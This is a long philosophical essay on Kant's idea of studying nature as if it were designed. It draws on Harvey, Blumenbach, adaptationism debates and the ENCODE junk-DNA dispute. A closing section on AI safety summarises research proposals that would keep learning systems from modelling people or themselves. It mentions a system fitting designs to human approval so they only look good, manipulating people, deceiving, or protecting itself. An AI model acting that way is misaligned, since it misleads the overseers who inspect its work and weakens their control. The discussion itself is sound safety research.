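According to the Appendix, an inquirer assumes a wise author of nature only relatively, to order what she observes, without holding that he exists. In a later chapter, the Canon of Pure Reason, Kant writes that he firmly believes in God, and he gives the needs of research as his reason (A826–827/B854–855). This makes it harder to say what state of mind "as if" describes. Someone who studies nature as if it had an author might believe that it has one, pretend that it does, or take it as a working premise.

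### Opinion, belief and knowledge

Kant's general term for taking something to be true is *Fürwahrhalten*, often translated as "assent". In the Canon he asks whether a person's assent rests on sufficient evidence about the thing itself, evidence that would count for anyone, and whether it is sufficient for the person herself (A822/B850). This gives him three kinds of assent:

- *Opinion*: she is aware that her assent is insufficient in both respects.
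- *Belief* (*Glaube*): her assent is sufficient for her, although she recognises that the evidence is not.
- *Knowledge*: her assent is sufficient in both respects.

Kant's example of belief is a doctor who has to treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. He looks at the symptoms, decides that consumption is most likely, and treats the patient for that. Another doctor might judge better, but this one needs a diagnosis to act on. Kant calls the doctor's assent *pragmatic belief* and suggests measuring its strength by a bet (A824–825/B852–853). People who assert something as if they could not be wrong will often stake one ducat on it but hesitate at ten. If they imagine staking the happiness of their whole lives, they become very timid.

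### Why Kant says he believes in a wise author

With many theoretical questions there is nothing for us to do, so no action forces us to decide. Kant thinks that we can still have something like pragmatic belief about some of them, which he calls *doctrinal belief* (A825/B853). For example, he would stake everything he has on there being inhabitants on at least one of the planets we see, if experience could ever settle the matter. He then puts belief in God in the same class, for these reasons:

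1. No explanation of anything in nature requires God, and we must explain things as if everything were mere nature.
2. But purposive unity is too important in applying reason to nature for us to ignore it, and experience offers many examples of it.
3. Kant knows only one condition under which this unity can guide research, namely the assumption that a supreme intelligence arranged everything for the wisest ends.
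4. So anyone who wants this guidance must assume a wise author. Nobody has to want it, but it is not an unimportant aim.
5. The results of research often confirm that the assumption is useful, and nothing decisive counts against it. To call it an opinion would therefore be saying far too little.

The first four steps support using the assumption. Step 5 is supposed to turn it into a belief, but Kant says only that research confirms that the assumption is useful, not that it is true. He seems aware of the difference, since he explains that "belief" here refers only to the guidance an idea gives him and to its effect on his own inquiries (A827/B855). He won't even call the world's author a hypothesis, because that would require him to know more about the nature of such a cause than he does.

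Kant also admits that doctrinal belief is unstable. Theoretical difficulties often make us lose hold of it, although we always come back to it (A827–828/B855–856). One would expect this of a belief held for its usefulness. If a critic asks how a being outside time could arrange anything, an anatomist cannot answer him by saying that her work goes better when she assumes such a being. The difficulty remains, but she comes back to the belief when she resumes her work, because it is useful there.

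Doctrinal belief is hard to reconcile even with the rest of the Canon. Two pages before introducing it, Kant says that in purely speculative matters we cannot make any judgments at all (A823/B851). *Kant and atheism* (2022) points out that the expression "doctrinal belief" appears nowhere else in his works, and suggests that Kant introduced the notion to rule out atheism as the default position, which his theory of knowledge would otherwise favour. This may explain why he mentions that nothing decisive counts against God's existence, but not why the belief should be firm, since suspending judgment would also avoid atheism.

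### An organ nobody recognises

Suppose an anatomist dissects a fish and finds a small sac she has never seen before. She might hold that the sac removes salt from the blood, that it has some use, or that a wise author arranged the bodies of animals.

She can treat the claim that the sac helps the fish get rid of salt like any other empirical claim. She asserts it when she has evidence, bets on it at suitable odds, and gives it up if fish without the sac get rid of salt just as well. No experiment can refute the claim that the sac has some use, but after years of failing to find one she would probably bet less on it.

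Kant's betting test doesn't work for the claim that nature has an author. He offered to bet that at least one other planet is inhabited, on the condition that experience could settle the question, and a traveller could in principle go and look. By his own account, no experience could show whether nature has an author, so nobody could ever win or lose a bet on it. The anatomist might accept such a bet just because she couldn't lose, so her acceptance wouldn't show what she believes.

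### Belief as a requirement of research

In *Belief in Kant*, the main modern defence of doctrinal belief, Chignell (2007) argues that Kant uses "subjectively sufficient" in two senses. It can mean that a person would, on reflection, cite evidence she takes to be sufficient, or that the assent has some other merit, such as letting her reach a goal. Kantian belief requires only the second, but this does not allow people to believe whatever they like. On Chignell's analysis of pragmatic belief, the goal must be appropriate, and the person must be unable to reach it without firmly assenting to the proposition or to a relevant alternative. Her evidence must also leave the question open and make the proposition at least as likely as any alternative.

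Chignell extends this account to theoretical questions that nobody in our position could settle. His example is a biologist who wants to discover new truths about organisms and organize them into a system. She spends much of her life looking for purposive unity, and according to Kant she needs a firm and stable presupposition to keep doing so. On this reading, the anatomist would assert that nature has an author, while admitting that she doesn't know it. She would still assert it if the sac turned out to be useless. But she could no longer justify the belief if another explanation became more likely, or if she found that she could do her research without it.

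It is doubtful that research requires this belief. Chignell doubts that Kant's doctor needs a firm belief. The doctor can treat the patient because he is convinced that consumption is the most likely illness, without firmly holding that the patient has it. To show that firm assent is sometimes necessary, Chignell describes a climber who has to jump a chasm to get home and will clear it only if he is sure that he will. The anatomist seems to be in the doctor's position. She can keep looking for the sac's use because most of the organs she has studied turned out to have one, and no dissection depends on how sure she is that nature has an author.

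Chignell concedes that belief in an author may not be the strongest philosophical example of theoretical belief, because Kant assumes that anyone who speaks of purposes is committed to a designer. A later article, *Kant on Theoretical (or ‘Doctrinal’) Belief and the Status of Metaphysics* (2024), focuses instead on the cosmological inference to an ultimate ground of things. It argues that this inference does not yield knowledge, but that for Kant we can still legitimately hold its conclusion as a firm belief. This defence does not depend on biology, but an ultimate ground need not be intelligent, so the anatomist could not learn from it what to look for in a fish.

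In a 2011 article, Lawrence Pasternack connects the idea of an author of nature with research in another way. As Hamid describes his view, the design argument is rational because this idea serves as a schema for seeking unity in nature. This explains well why the idea might help the anatomist, but she can think of an author without believing in one. So Pasternack's account supports using the idea more than it supports believing that an author exists.

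### Research without belief

Hamid rejects both defences. He sees little reason why working scientists need to believe in a creator, and points out that some successful eighteenth-century science had no connection with natural theology. He also thinks the assumption gives them no specific guidance. If all they need is confidence that nature is orderly, they can get it from any of the four systems Kant compares in 1790. Even a follower of Spinoza, who denies any design, can expect to discover laws.

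Hamid therefore looks for another reason why Kant prefers theism. In §73 Kant says theism has the advantage of introducing an intentional cause of purposive things (5:395), and Hamid stresses that only the theist's cause is separate from the world. Hamid thinks this separation matters for morality and not for research. Kant believes in God on moral grounds and uses the design argument to defend this belief against people who say it makes no sense.

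Hamid finds an example in Kant's lectures on religion from the 1780s. A critic objects that a being that lacks nothing could have no reason to create a world. Kant compares God's will with that of a generous person, who takes pleasure in doing good without hoping to gain anything. The comparison answers the objection but does not prove that God exists. In the same lectures, Kant says that theology cannot be used to explain the appearances of nature (28:998).

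On Hamid's reading, the anatomist asserts nothing about an author of nature when she studies the sac, so no result could force her to retract a claim about one. If she believes in God, her reasons are moral, and organs like the sac at most help her to imagine nature as the work of a will.

This describes her work better than doctrinal belief does, but it does not fit everything Kant wrote. In the Canon he says that his belief in a wise author is, strictly speaking, not practical, and that the study of nature's purposes must always produce it (A827/B855). Hamid grants that Kant often gives the design argument a theoretical role but thinks Kant's reasons are weak, so he is partly correcting Kant. The comparison with Spinoza's follower also leaves out that the anatomist expects the sac to do something for the fish, and not just to obey the laws of nature, which even a useless sac would do. Still,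 she can base this expectation on other organs and doesn't need any of the four systems.

### Useful fiction

In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger claimed Kant as a predecessor. He distinguished hypotheses, which scientists hope to show are true, from fictions, which people know are false or even contradictory but keep because they help them calculate or act. A surveyor mapping a village, for instance, treats the ground as flat although she knows that the earth is round.

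Some of Kant's wording supports Vaihinger's reading. Besides comparing systematic unity to an imaginary focus, Kant calls ideas of reason "heuristic fictions" (A771/B799). If the wise author is a fiction in Vaihinger's sense, the anatomist asserts nothing about him outside the fiction, and she would bet against his existence if anyone could settle the bet. Contrary evidence does not trouble her, since she already considers the assumption false. She drops it only when it stops being useful.

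But the surveyor has measurements that show the earth is round, and the anatomist has no comparable evidence about whether nature has an author. In the same sentence where he mentions heuristic fictions, Kant says that we think ideas of reason only *problematically*, by which he means that we leave open whether anything corresponds to them. Vaihinger's reading therefore makes the anatomist an atheist, and Kant thinks she has no more right to atheism than to dogmatic theism.

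A fictionalist could drop the claim that the assumption is false. The anatomist would then tell herself a story about an author and take no view on whether it is true. This version is closer to Kant's view, but it no longer explains how her attitude differs from simply using a premise.

### Accepting a premise without believing it

Several philosophers have distinguished believing a proposition from accepting it. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which we don't choose. To accept something is to choose a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it while feeling sure that he is guilty.

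Michael Bratman, in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992), adds that acceptance can vary with the task. Someone planning a building project may assume that every part of the work will cost the highest figure in the likely range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend then offers him a bet on the actual total, he reasons from a lower figure. He can do this without changing his mind about the costs, because he accepted the high figure for planning but didn't believe it.

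Acceptance fits relative supposition well. Kant allows the anatomist to assume an author of nature for the purpose of studying it, without committing her to that assumption elsewhere. The assumption is justified by what she can do with it. Refusing to bet on it would not show that she was insincere in the laboratory.

Chignell thinks that acceptance also fits the belief Kant describes in the Canon. He points out that Kant sometimes calls belief *Annehmung* ("acceptance"), and he leaves open whether Kantian belief is belief in the modern sense. On this view, the anatomist may firmly accept an author, and even assert and defend his existence, without feeling that he exists. This makes Chignell's reading easier to defend against the objection that nobody can choose what to believe, though the reading fits Kant's remarks about instability less well. A person who has adopted a policy can keep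 to it whatever doubts she feels, as the lawyer does. But Kant describes people who lose hold of their belief because of theoretical difficulties and inevitably return to it, which sounds more like a feeling of conviction that comes and goes.

Relative supposition also differs from ordinary acceptance in the conclusions it allows. The lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent can conclude that somebody else took the money and look for that person. Kant forbids the anatomist to draw such conclusions from the idea of an author. She may not argue that a wise author would have wanted fish to remove salt in a certain way and that the sac must therefore do so, since this would be perverted reason. She may use "this sac has some use" as a premise, because it gives her reason to examine what the sac is connected to and what happens when it is missing. The thought of an author only helps her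 imagine what a useful arrangement would be like.

So the anatomist accepts, while she investigates the organ, that it has a use. She thinks of an author without accepting or rejecting his existence. This description covers most of what Kant says in the Appendix. It leaves out the firm belief Kant describes in the Canon, but she does not need that belief for her work.

### How belief in God moves to moral ground

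By 1790 Kant had largely stopped defending a belief in God based on research. In §90 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* he considers strict proof, analogy, probable opinion and hypothesis, and concludes that no theoretical argument can justify even the lowest degree of assent to God's existence (5:461–466). He therefore denies that evidence of design makes an author even somewhat likely. Probable evidence, he argues, is part of a body of evidence that would give us certainty if it were complete, so it must be of the same kind as the missing part. Observations of nature could never add up to certainty about something beyond nature, so he thinks they do not bring us any nearer to it.

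He also reclassifies the claim that other planets are inhabited, from a strong belief in 1781 to a matter of opinion in §91, because someone who got close enough could check it. He now reserves faith for what morality requires us to assume, namely God, immortality and the highest good (5:469).

Chignell allows that Kant may have become less open to theoretical belief in design by this time, but still finds traces of theoretical acceptance in the book. In §87, for instance, Kant says that purposes in nature give our reflecting judgment sufficient ground to assume an intelligent cause (5:447). But this can mean only that we have to think of such a cause, as Kant had argued about organisms, which is much weaker than the firm belief of 1781.

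In §85, Kant raises a new objection to physico-theology, that observing nature cannot tell us what the world is for. Grass feeds cattle and cattle feed people, but we can then ask why there should be people. We find in nature only purposes that depend on further purposes, never a *final purpose*, one that needs no other to justify it. Without a final purpose, Kant says, we may think of a cause with the understanding of an artist, but we have no reason to call it wise (5:440–441). Reimarus had inferred God's wisdom from the bees' skill, but Kant suggests that, for all we can observe, God might produce his works from the necessity of his own nature, as animals build by instinct.

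Kant finds a final purpose only in human beings as moral agents, because they alone can set themselves ends by a law that does not depend on anything in nature (5:435). He builds his moral argument for God on this (5:450–453):

1. The moral law commands us to promote the *highest good*, a world in which people are virtuous and happy in proportion to their virtue.
2. Nature does not connect virtue with happiness by any rule we can discover. Honest people suffer poverty, disease and early death like everyone else.
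3. We cannot sincerely pursue an aim that we consider impossible.
4. We can conceive of the highest good as possible only if a moral author governs nature.
5. So we must assume that there is such an author.

This gives Kant the determinate concept of God that he could not get from observing nature. The moral author must be all-knowing to judge people's inmost intentions, and all-powerful to make the whole of nature agree with the highest good (5:444). Kant does not claim that duty depends on God. He describes a righteous man, like Spinoza, who is convinced there is no God and still does what is right without seeking reward. This man remains bound by the moral law, but Kant thinks he must give up the highest good as unattainable unless he assumes a moral author (5:452–453).

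A critic can object to the move from step 3 to step 4. A doctor can work hard for a patient without being sure that a cure exists, as long as she doesn't know that there is none. Similarly, someone can promote the highest good while leaving open whether it can be achieved. In the lectures Hamid discusses, Kant says that the least theology a religion requires is that the concept of God be possible and not contradict the laws of the understanding (28:998). If that is enough, the moral argument supports hope more clearly than it supports belief.

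In 1787 Thomas Wizenmann raised a different objection, which Chignell discusses. A man in love may need the beautiful woman he has imagined to be real, but his need does not make her real. Kant agrees, but replies that the lover's need comes from an inclination, whereas the need to assume God comes from a moral law that binds every rational being (5:143–144). The need to assume God is therefore not a private wish, though it still isn't evidence that God exists. Kant says in a note to §87 that he is not trying to prove God's existence to a sceptic. He claims only that someone who wants to think consistently about morality must include God among her practical assumptions.

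Kant separates the moral argument for God from the design argument. He imagines rational beings surrounded by a nature with no clear trace of organisation, only crude matter and its mechanical effects (5:478–479). They would have no reason to infer an intelligent author from what they saw. But they would still be under the moral law, so they would have the same moral ground for belief in God as we do. Purposes in nature are a welcome confirmation of the moral argument, but it does not depend on them.

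He also gives a new explanation of why the design argument convinces so many people. In 1781 he had said that its defenders quietly switch to the cosmological proof. Now he says that people unknowingly combine their admiration for nature with a moral argument that everyone carries within them (5:477–478). They see great skill in an animal's body, and because they already think the world has a moral purpose, they credit its maker with wisdom as well.

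This separation means that the anatomist's faith gives her no reason to expect the sac to have a use. Kant's imagined beings share the moral ground for that faith, even though their world has no organs to explain.

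## Whether assuming purposes has helped science

Kant thought that assuming purposes in nature could lead to discoveries, and that at worst we would look for a purpose and find only a mechanism. He gave little historical evidence for either claim. Biology provides better tests than his example of the earth's shape, because anatomists had long assumed that the parts of animals have uses, and some described how they reasoned from that assumption.

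### Harvey and the valves in the veins

In 1628 the English physician William Harvey announced that the heart drives blood around the body in a circle. Most physicians at the time followed Galen, a second-century Greek doctor who had described two separate systems of blood, as McDonough explains in *Not Dead Yet* (2020). In Galen's account, dark blood made from food moved slowly back and forth in the veins and nourished the flesh. Some of it seeped through the wall of the heart, mixed with a spirit drawn from the lungs, and became the bright blood of the arteries. The body used up both kinds and kept making more.

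Harvey had studied at Padua with the anatomist Hieronymus Fabricius, who published pictures of small flaps inside the veins. Fabricius assumed that these valves had a use, and thought that they kept blood from collecting in the lower parts of the body. Harvey, in *On the Motion of the Heart*, rejects this use and three others:

- *Holding blood up against its own weight.* The valves in the jugular veins of the neck point downwards, so they would stop blood from rising. Dogs and oxen also have valves in places where an upright posture can't be the reason for them.
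- *Protecting the head from apoplexy.* Harvey answers that during sleep the arteries affect the head more than the veins do.
- *Keeping blood in the small branches.* Some valves occur where the vein has no branches.
- *Slowing the blood on its way out from the centre.* It would slow down anyway as it passed from wide vessels into narrow ones.

The valves all open towards the heart, whether that is up or down. When Harvey pushed a probe along a vein from the trunk towards the branches, the valves soon stopped it, but it slid through easily in the other direction. He also described a test that readers could try on a living arm. He tied a bandage above the elbow to make the veins swell, pressed one finger on a vein, and with another finger stroked the blood upwards past the next valve. The emptied stretch stayed empty until he lifted the first finger, and then it filled from below. So blood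 in the veins moves towards the heart and cannot flow back.

This counted against Galen's to-and-fro motion, but it didn't yet show that the same blood comes round again. To show this, Harvey assumed that the heart expels one drachm, an eighth of an ounce, at each beat, and beats a thousand times in half an hour. It would then send out 125 ounces in that time. Food could not replace blood at that rate, so the blood had to be returning. His figure was far too low, since a resting heart pumps about five litres a minute, but it was high enough for the argument.

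Not long before Harvey died, the chemist Robert Boyle asked him what had first made him think that blood circulates. In the answer McDonough quotes, Harvey had noticed which way the valves opened and could not believe that "so provident a cause as nature" had placed so many of them without design. He thought the most probable design was that blood went out through the arteries and came back through the veins.

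Boyle's story deserves some caution because he published it in 1688, about thirty years after the conversation, in a book defending the use of purposes in science. Harvey lists several sources for the idea, including dissections of living animals, the size of the vessels and the arrangement of the valves. He says he began to think that blood moved in a circle when he could not see how food could supply so much of it. The Linda Hall Library also identifies his calculation of the quantity of blood as the crucial step. But assuming a purpose played some part even there, because Harvey took the width of the vessels as a sign that a lot of blood passes through them. He reasoned that nature does nothing in vain and would not have made them so large for no purpose.

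The assumption that the valves had a use therefore gave Harvey a good question, and he could check each proposed use. He could not have found the right use from the assumption alone, since Fabricius had made it too and settled on the wrong one. Harvey learned which way the blood could move from his tests with the probe and the finger, and someone who thought that the valves had come about by accident would have learned the same from those tests.

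Harvey went on to ask what the circulation is for, and this time the assumption misled him. He thought that blood cools and thickens in the limbs and must return to the heart to recover its heat and spirits. The heart does not restore blood in this way. Blood chiefly recovers oxygen, which it takes up in the lungs. Harvey had no test of his proposed purpose as direct as the finger on the vein, and he relied largely on how fitting the purpose seemed.

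McDonough uses Harvey's discovery of the circulation to answer the philosopher Francis Bacon, who had compared explanations by purpose to virgins dedicated to God because both produce nothing. McDonough argues that a defender of purposes only has to show that some appeals to them get results, and Harvey's work meets that standard. It is harder to know whether anyone would have discovered the circulation without thinking about uses, since the calculation might have been enough.

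Harvey believed that nature had made the valves for the sake of what they do, and said so. But none of his tests depended on this belief, so someone who only studied the valves as if they had a purpose, as Kant later recommended, could have made the same discovery.

### Whether a designer tells anyone what to look for

Hamid applies his complaint about the lack of specific guidance to physics as well as anatomy. The hypothesis of a designer does not direct an anatomist to look for particular kinds of form, or a physicist to look for explanations in which nature takes the best of several possible paths rather than for mechanical explanations.

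Harvey's case supports Hamid up to a point. Harvey and Fabricius could both believe in a wise author, and that belief favoured neither man's account of the valves. To predict anything from it, they would have needed to know how a wise author builds veins, which they could learn only by examining veins.

But the maxim "this part has a use" does guide an anatomist's work. She can ask what the part is connected to, which way it moves, whether related animals have it, and what goes wrong when she ties it off or removes it. Different uses also require different arrangements. If a valve's use is to hold blood up against its weight, it should open upwards wherever it is, but if its use is to return blood to the heart, it should open downwards in the neck. These predictions follow from a proposed use and some mechanics, neither of which requires a designer.

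In defending the appeal to purposes, Boyle distinguished two kinds of reasoning. In what he called physical reasoning, we suppose that a thing has some end and draw conclusions about its nature. In metaphysical reasoning, we start from a thing's usefulness and draw conclusions about what God intended. One of his examples of physical reasoning concerns the eye. Anatomists had taught for centuries that the lens was the seat of vision. The astronomer Christoph Scheiner rejected this because the lens lacks several properties that the seat of vision would need, most of which the retina has. Boyle appealed to the skill and providence of nature, but the argument works just as well without them, since whatever part does the seeing must have the properties that seeing requires.

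Hamid accepts that supposing functional design in anatomy can be fruitful, so he does not object to the maxim about parts. His objection counts against the stronger view that inquirers need the thought of an author. It may also explain why assuming purposes has helped anatomy more than geology. An anatomist can watch an animal sicken when a part fails, but someone who assumes that a mountain range has a use has no comparable failure to look for, and so no way to choose among the uses she can imagine.

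### Blumenbach's formative drive

One physician's discovery might be luck, but Lenoir (1980) made a much larger claim for Kant's method in *Kant, Blumenbach, and Vital Materialism in German Biology*, and developed it in a book two years later. He argued that from the 1790s a succession of German biologists followed a research programme that combined mechanism and purpose roughly as Kant had recommended. They took the purposive organisation of living things as given, without trying to explain its origin, and investigated the physical and chemical processes by which organisms grow and maintain themselves. Lenoir traced the programme from Blumenbach to the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who discovered the mammalian egg in 1827. If Lenoir is right, studying nature as if it were designed helped to guide good science for two generations.

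Blumenbach had come to his central idea before he read Kant on organisms. In the late 1770s he cut pieces off freshwater polyps and watched the missing parts grow back. The restored animals were smaller than before, however well he fed them. He inferred that the polyp was reshaping the material it had left. This did not fit the theory of preformation, so he proposed the formative drive, or *Bildungstrieb*, which was supposed to repair an organism as well as form it. In a letter of August 1790, Kant credited Blumenbach with uniting two kinds of explanation, the mechanical and the purposive, that people had thought incompatible.

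The historian Robert Richards argued in 2000 that this agreement was a misunderstanding. According to Richards, Blumenbach regarded the drive as a real cause in matter, whereas Kant took it as support for his own view that purposes only guide our judgment. Richards also thinks Kant wrongly supposed that Blumenbach's drive worked only in already organised matter, because Blumenbach described it as giving form to unformed reproductive material. John Zammito, who re-examined Lenoir's thesis in 2012, likewise concluded that Blumenbach did not hold Kant's view, and that naturalists who borrowed Kant's language largely ignored his restriction on it.

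The misunderstanding may have arisen because Blumenbach sounded as modest as Kant when he compared his drive with Newton's gravity. He said that we know the drive's regular effects from experience, although its cause is hidden. But Newton was sure that bodies attract one another and left open only why they do. Blumenbach seems to have been equally sure that there is a formative drive, so Richards and Zammito probably have the better account of what he believed.

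In *Between Reimarus and Kant* (2021), Zammito adds that Blumenbach deliberately separated his drive from the other formative forces that naturalists had found in the physical world, and that this separation was decisive for Kant. Zammito argues that Blumenbach drew on Reimarus in doing so. If so, a concept that Kant praised for keeping the supernatural out of biology came partly from the writer whose design argument Kant had rejected.

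Lenoir could still be right about how these biologists worked. They could start from organisation and look for the processes that sustain it, whatever they thought the formative drive was. Their success would then support Kant's claim that assuming purposes is useful. It would give much less support to his advice not to assert them, since Blumenbach and others did assert them in their research.

### Explaining every trait as an adaptation

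After Darwin, biologists who asked what a part was for usually meant what advantage had led natural selection to favour it. In "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of assuming that every part had such an advantage. Their title refers to the tapering triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on round arches unavoidably creates these spaces. Artists then filled each one with a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the space for the picture.

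Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection produces adaptations but objected to how biologists explained particular traits. Biologists divided an animal into separate traits and proposed an advantage for each, often requiring only that the explanation be plausible. When the evidence went against one proposal, they replaced it with another, and when they ran out of proposals, they concluded that nobody yet understood the animal well enough.

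One of the paper's examples is a study of mountain bluebirds. A researcher put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates fiercely the first time and much less in the later trials. The researcher explained this as an adaptation against being cuckolded, since a rival is a greater threat before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the model was stuffed. The researcher could have checked this by showing the model to other males for the first time after their mates had laid. He may not have thought of this control because the adaptive explanation already seemed good enough.

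The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that asking what an organ does had led to every advance in physiology, and cited Harvey's question about the valves. He also mentioned the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that shrinks after childhood. Many doctors had supposed that it did little or nothing in adults. In 1961 Jacques Miller reported that mice whose thymus he had removed soon after birth could not reject skin grafts from other mice. The gland proved to be essential to the development of the immune system, which anyone who had stopped asking what it does would have missed.

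Mayr's reply justifies asking whether a part has a use, but not assuming that it has one. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 2015 that this difference affects research. A biologist who asks "What is this trait for?" will accept only a function as an answer, while one who asks "What accounts for this trait?" can also consider that it might be a by-product. Men have nipples, for example, because women need them to feed their children and embryos of both sexes begin to develop on a common plan. A biologist who looked only for a use for men's nipples would never find this explanation.

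The nipples also suggest when someone who follows Kant's maxim about organs may stop searching for a part's use. Biologists may not be able to prove that a part is useless, but they can stop looking for a use once they have good evidence that the part exists for another reason.

### How much of the human genome has a function

A recent dispute in genetics raises the same problem on a larger scale. Less than 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when genes are active, but for decades many geneticists thought most of the noncoding DNA was junk, left behind by copying errors and by pieces of DNA that spread through the genome without benefiting the organism.

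In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large international consortium, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to 80.4% of the human genome. Its researchers had run many kinds of test on 147 types of human cell. They counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it took part in at least one reproducible biochemical event in at least one cell type. For example, a cell might copy the stretch into RNA, a protein might bind to it, or the proteins that package it might carry certain chemical marks. Without the stretches that qualified only through RNA copying or broad packaging marks, the figure fell to 44.2%. *Science* covered the results under a headline that called them a eulogy for junk DNA.

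Two years later Chris Rands and colleagues put the functional share at 8.2%, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2%. They measured evolutionary constraint by comparing the genomes of different mammals and looking for regions that had gained or lost fewer pieces of DNA than expected by chance. Selection tends to remove changes that harm their carriers, so DNA in which changes are harmful alters more slowly than DNA in which they make no difference.

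So the 80% figure measures how much of the genome is active somewhere, and the 8.2% figure measures how much of it selection protects from change. Both could be correct. The dispute was over which should be called "function". Dan Graur and colleagues argued in 2013 that ENCODE had confused what something does with what it is for. A heart pumps blood, but it also makes a thumping noise and adds weight, and nobody calls those its functions. Biochemical activity can be a side effect in the same way. Constraint is also an imperfect measure of function, because it can miss DNA that became useful recently or that matters only for its length.

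Members of ENCODE accepted in 2014 that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence give different estimates of how much of the genome is functional, and that none is enough alone. Later estimates based on evolutionary constraint have stayed much closer to 8% than to 80%. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 mammal species and found that at least 10.7% of the human genome is constrained. Graur has argued that at most about 25% of the genome is functional, because if much more were, so many new mutations would be harmful that people would need unrealistically large families to make up for the losses.

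Experiments have since tested how much activity DNA shows when it has no evolved function. In 2024 Brendan Camellato and colleagues built a stretch of human DNA with its sequence reversed, which destroyed its biological information, and put it into yeast and mouse stem cells. The yeast copied it widely into RNA, while the mouse cells kept it silent. Activity therefore proves little about function in yeast but may be better evidence in mammals. However, in the same year Ishika Luthra and colleagues used computer models to predict that randomised DNA in human cells would often carry the packaging marks ENCODE had counted. Researchers still do not know how much of the activity in human cells is noise.

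Some laboratories that assume DNA has a use will spend time on DNA that turns out to do nothing, though the results they obtain along the way are still correct. That time can be worth spending. Zoonomia identified about 100 million positions in the genome as constrained, and about half of them had no known function in ENCODE's catalogue. A geneticist has good reason to assume that the positions with no known function do something and to try to find out what.

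The other harm arises when researchers treat the assumption of purpose as a fact instead of a guide. Once any activity counts as a function, they no longer need to ask whether a particular stretch of DNA has one, and the error can spread through every later study that relies on the label. Kant's claim that the assumption does no harm does not cover this use of it. ENCODE's later catalogues use a more careful label, "candidate". In 2020 the project listed 926,535 candidate regulatory elements, covering 7.9% of the genome, and a later version lists more than two million. A candidate is something to test, which is close to the status Kant wanted purposes to have.

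### Functions without a designer

In Graur's example of the heart, pumping is a function and thumping is a side effect. Many biologists explain the difference by natural selection, which preserved hearts because pumping helped earlier animals survive and thumping did not. Some philosophers and other biologists prefer an explanation closer to Kant's description of a tree, whose parts produce and maintain one another.

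Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave a precise version in 2009, which Moreno and Mossio developed in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). On their *organisational* account, a part has a function when it meets three conditions:

1. It helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to.
2. That organisation in turn helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system contains different parts that contribute in different ways.

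A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps blood moving to the rest of the body, and the body feeds and repairs the heart. Harvey had already noticed that the heart supplies itself with blood through the coronary vessels. The heart's thumping fails the first condition because it maintains nothing. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax it burns, but it fails the third condition because it has no differentiated parts.

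Reproduction is a problem for this account. An acorn does nothing to maintain the oak that produced it, yet producing new trees was the first thing Kant mentioned when he called a tree a natural purpose. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied in 2011 that the relevant system can extend over several generations, so that an acorn helps to maintain an organisation that parent and offspring share. This gives the acorn a function but makes the boundaries of the system harder to draw.

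Defenders of organisational accounts often trace them to Kant, although they reject the limit he placed on talk of purposes. In "Life after Kant" (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela argued that organisms really are natural purposes, because a living thing continually produces itself and has a stake in continuing to exist. Andrea Gambarotto and Auguste Nahas pointed out in 2022 how far this kind of view departs from Kant's, since it makes purpose constitutive and he treated it as only regulative.

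Whether this is an objection depends on what "purpose" means. The organisational account does not imply a cause that acts according to a concept, which Kant refused to assert. Someone who accepts the account can therefore say that the heart has a function without saying anything about an author of nature. But a strict Kantian can reply that the account uses "purpose" in a different sense from Kant's. On Teufel's reading, purposiveness refers to an origin in a concept, and a body could maintain itself without such an origin.

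Defenders of the organisational account also have to justify Ginsborg's contrast between a defective heart and a cracked stone. They say that an organism exists only as long as its parts do their work, so the organism's own existence sets the standard for them. This dependence shows what will happen if the heart stops, but critics can ask why continuing to exist should be a standard for the organism when it is not one for the stone.

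The organisational account mainly changes what a working biologist may assert. She can say outright that the heart's function is to pump blood, because she can check that the heart meets the three conditions. The claim that every part of an organism has a function becomes a generalisation she can also check, and men's nipples and much of the genome are probably exceptions. She can still use the claim as a rule when she finds a part she doesn't recognise.

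## How a learning system could model its tasks as purposeful

A machine can also search by assuming that things have uses, but its tasks, unlike the anatomist's fish, usually come from somebody who chose them. Here a *learner* is a system that improves through tasks and feedback, and its *trainer* is whoever chooses them. Some proposals for safer AI would keep a learner from modelling people, or from modelling itself. Such a learner might still infer from its tasks that somebody made them, as one can with a puzzle when everything in it turns out to be needed. So it matters whether a learner can benefit from assuming purposes in its tasks without concluding that it has a trainer.

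### Keeping people and the self out of the model

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued against modelling people. They imagine that people ask an AI system to design public transport for a new city and then inspect the design. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may fit the design to their approval, so that the design looks good even if it isn't. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good is more likely to be good. They add that a good model of human psychology would make it easier for a system to manipulate people. But they admit that leaving people out is difficult, since even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them.

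In the same year, Steven Byrnes's *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposed a system that predicts missing pieces of data and has no concept of "me" in its model of the world. It might learn from news stories that an AI project is using a supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. Byrnes thought that such a system would not deceive people or protect itself, because it would not know that it was a computation running somewhere. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to build one, and that it often helps a predictor to know that it affects the world. About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe system that only answers questions. He has since also lost enthusiasm for the wider approach.

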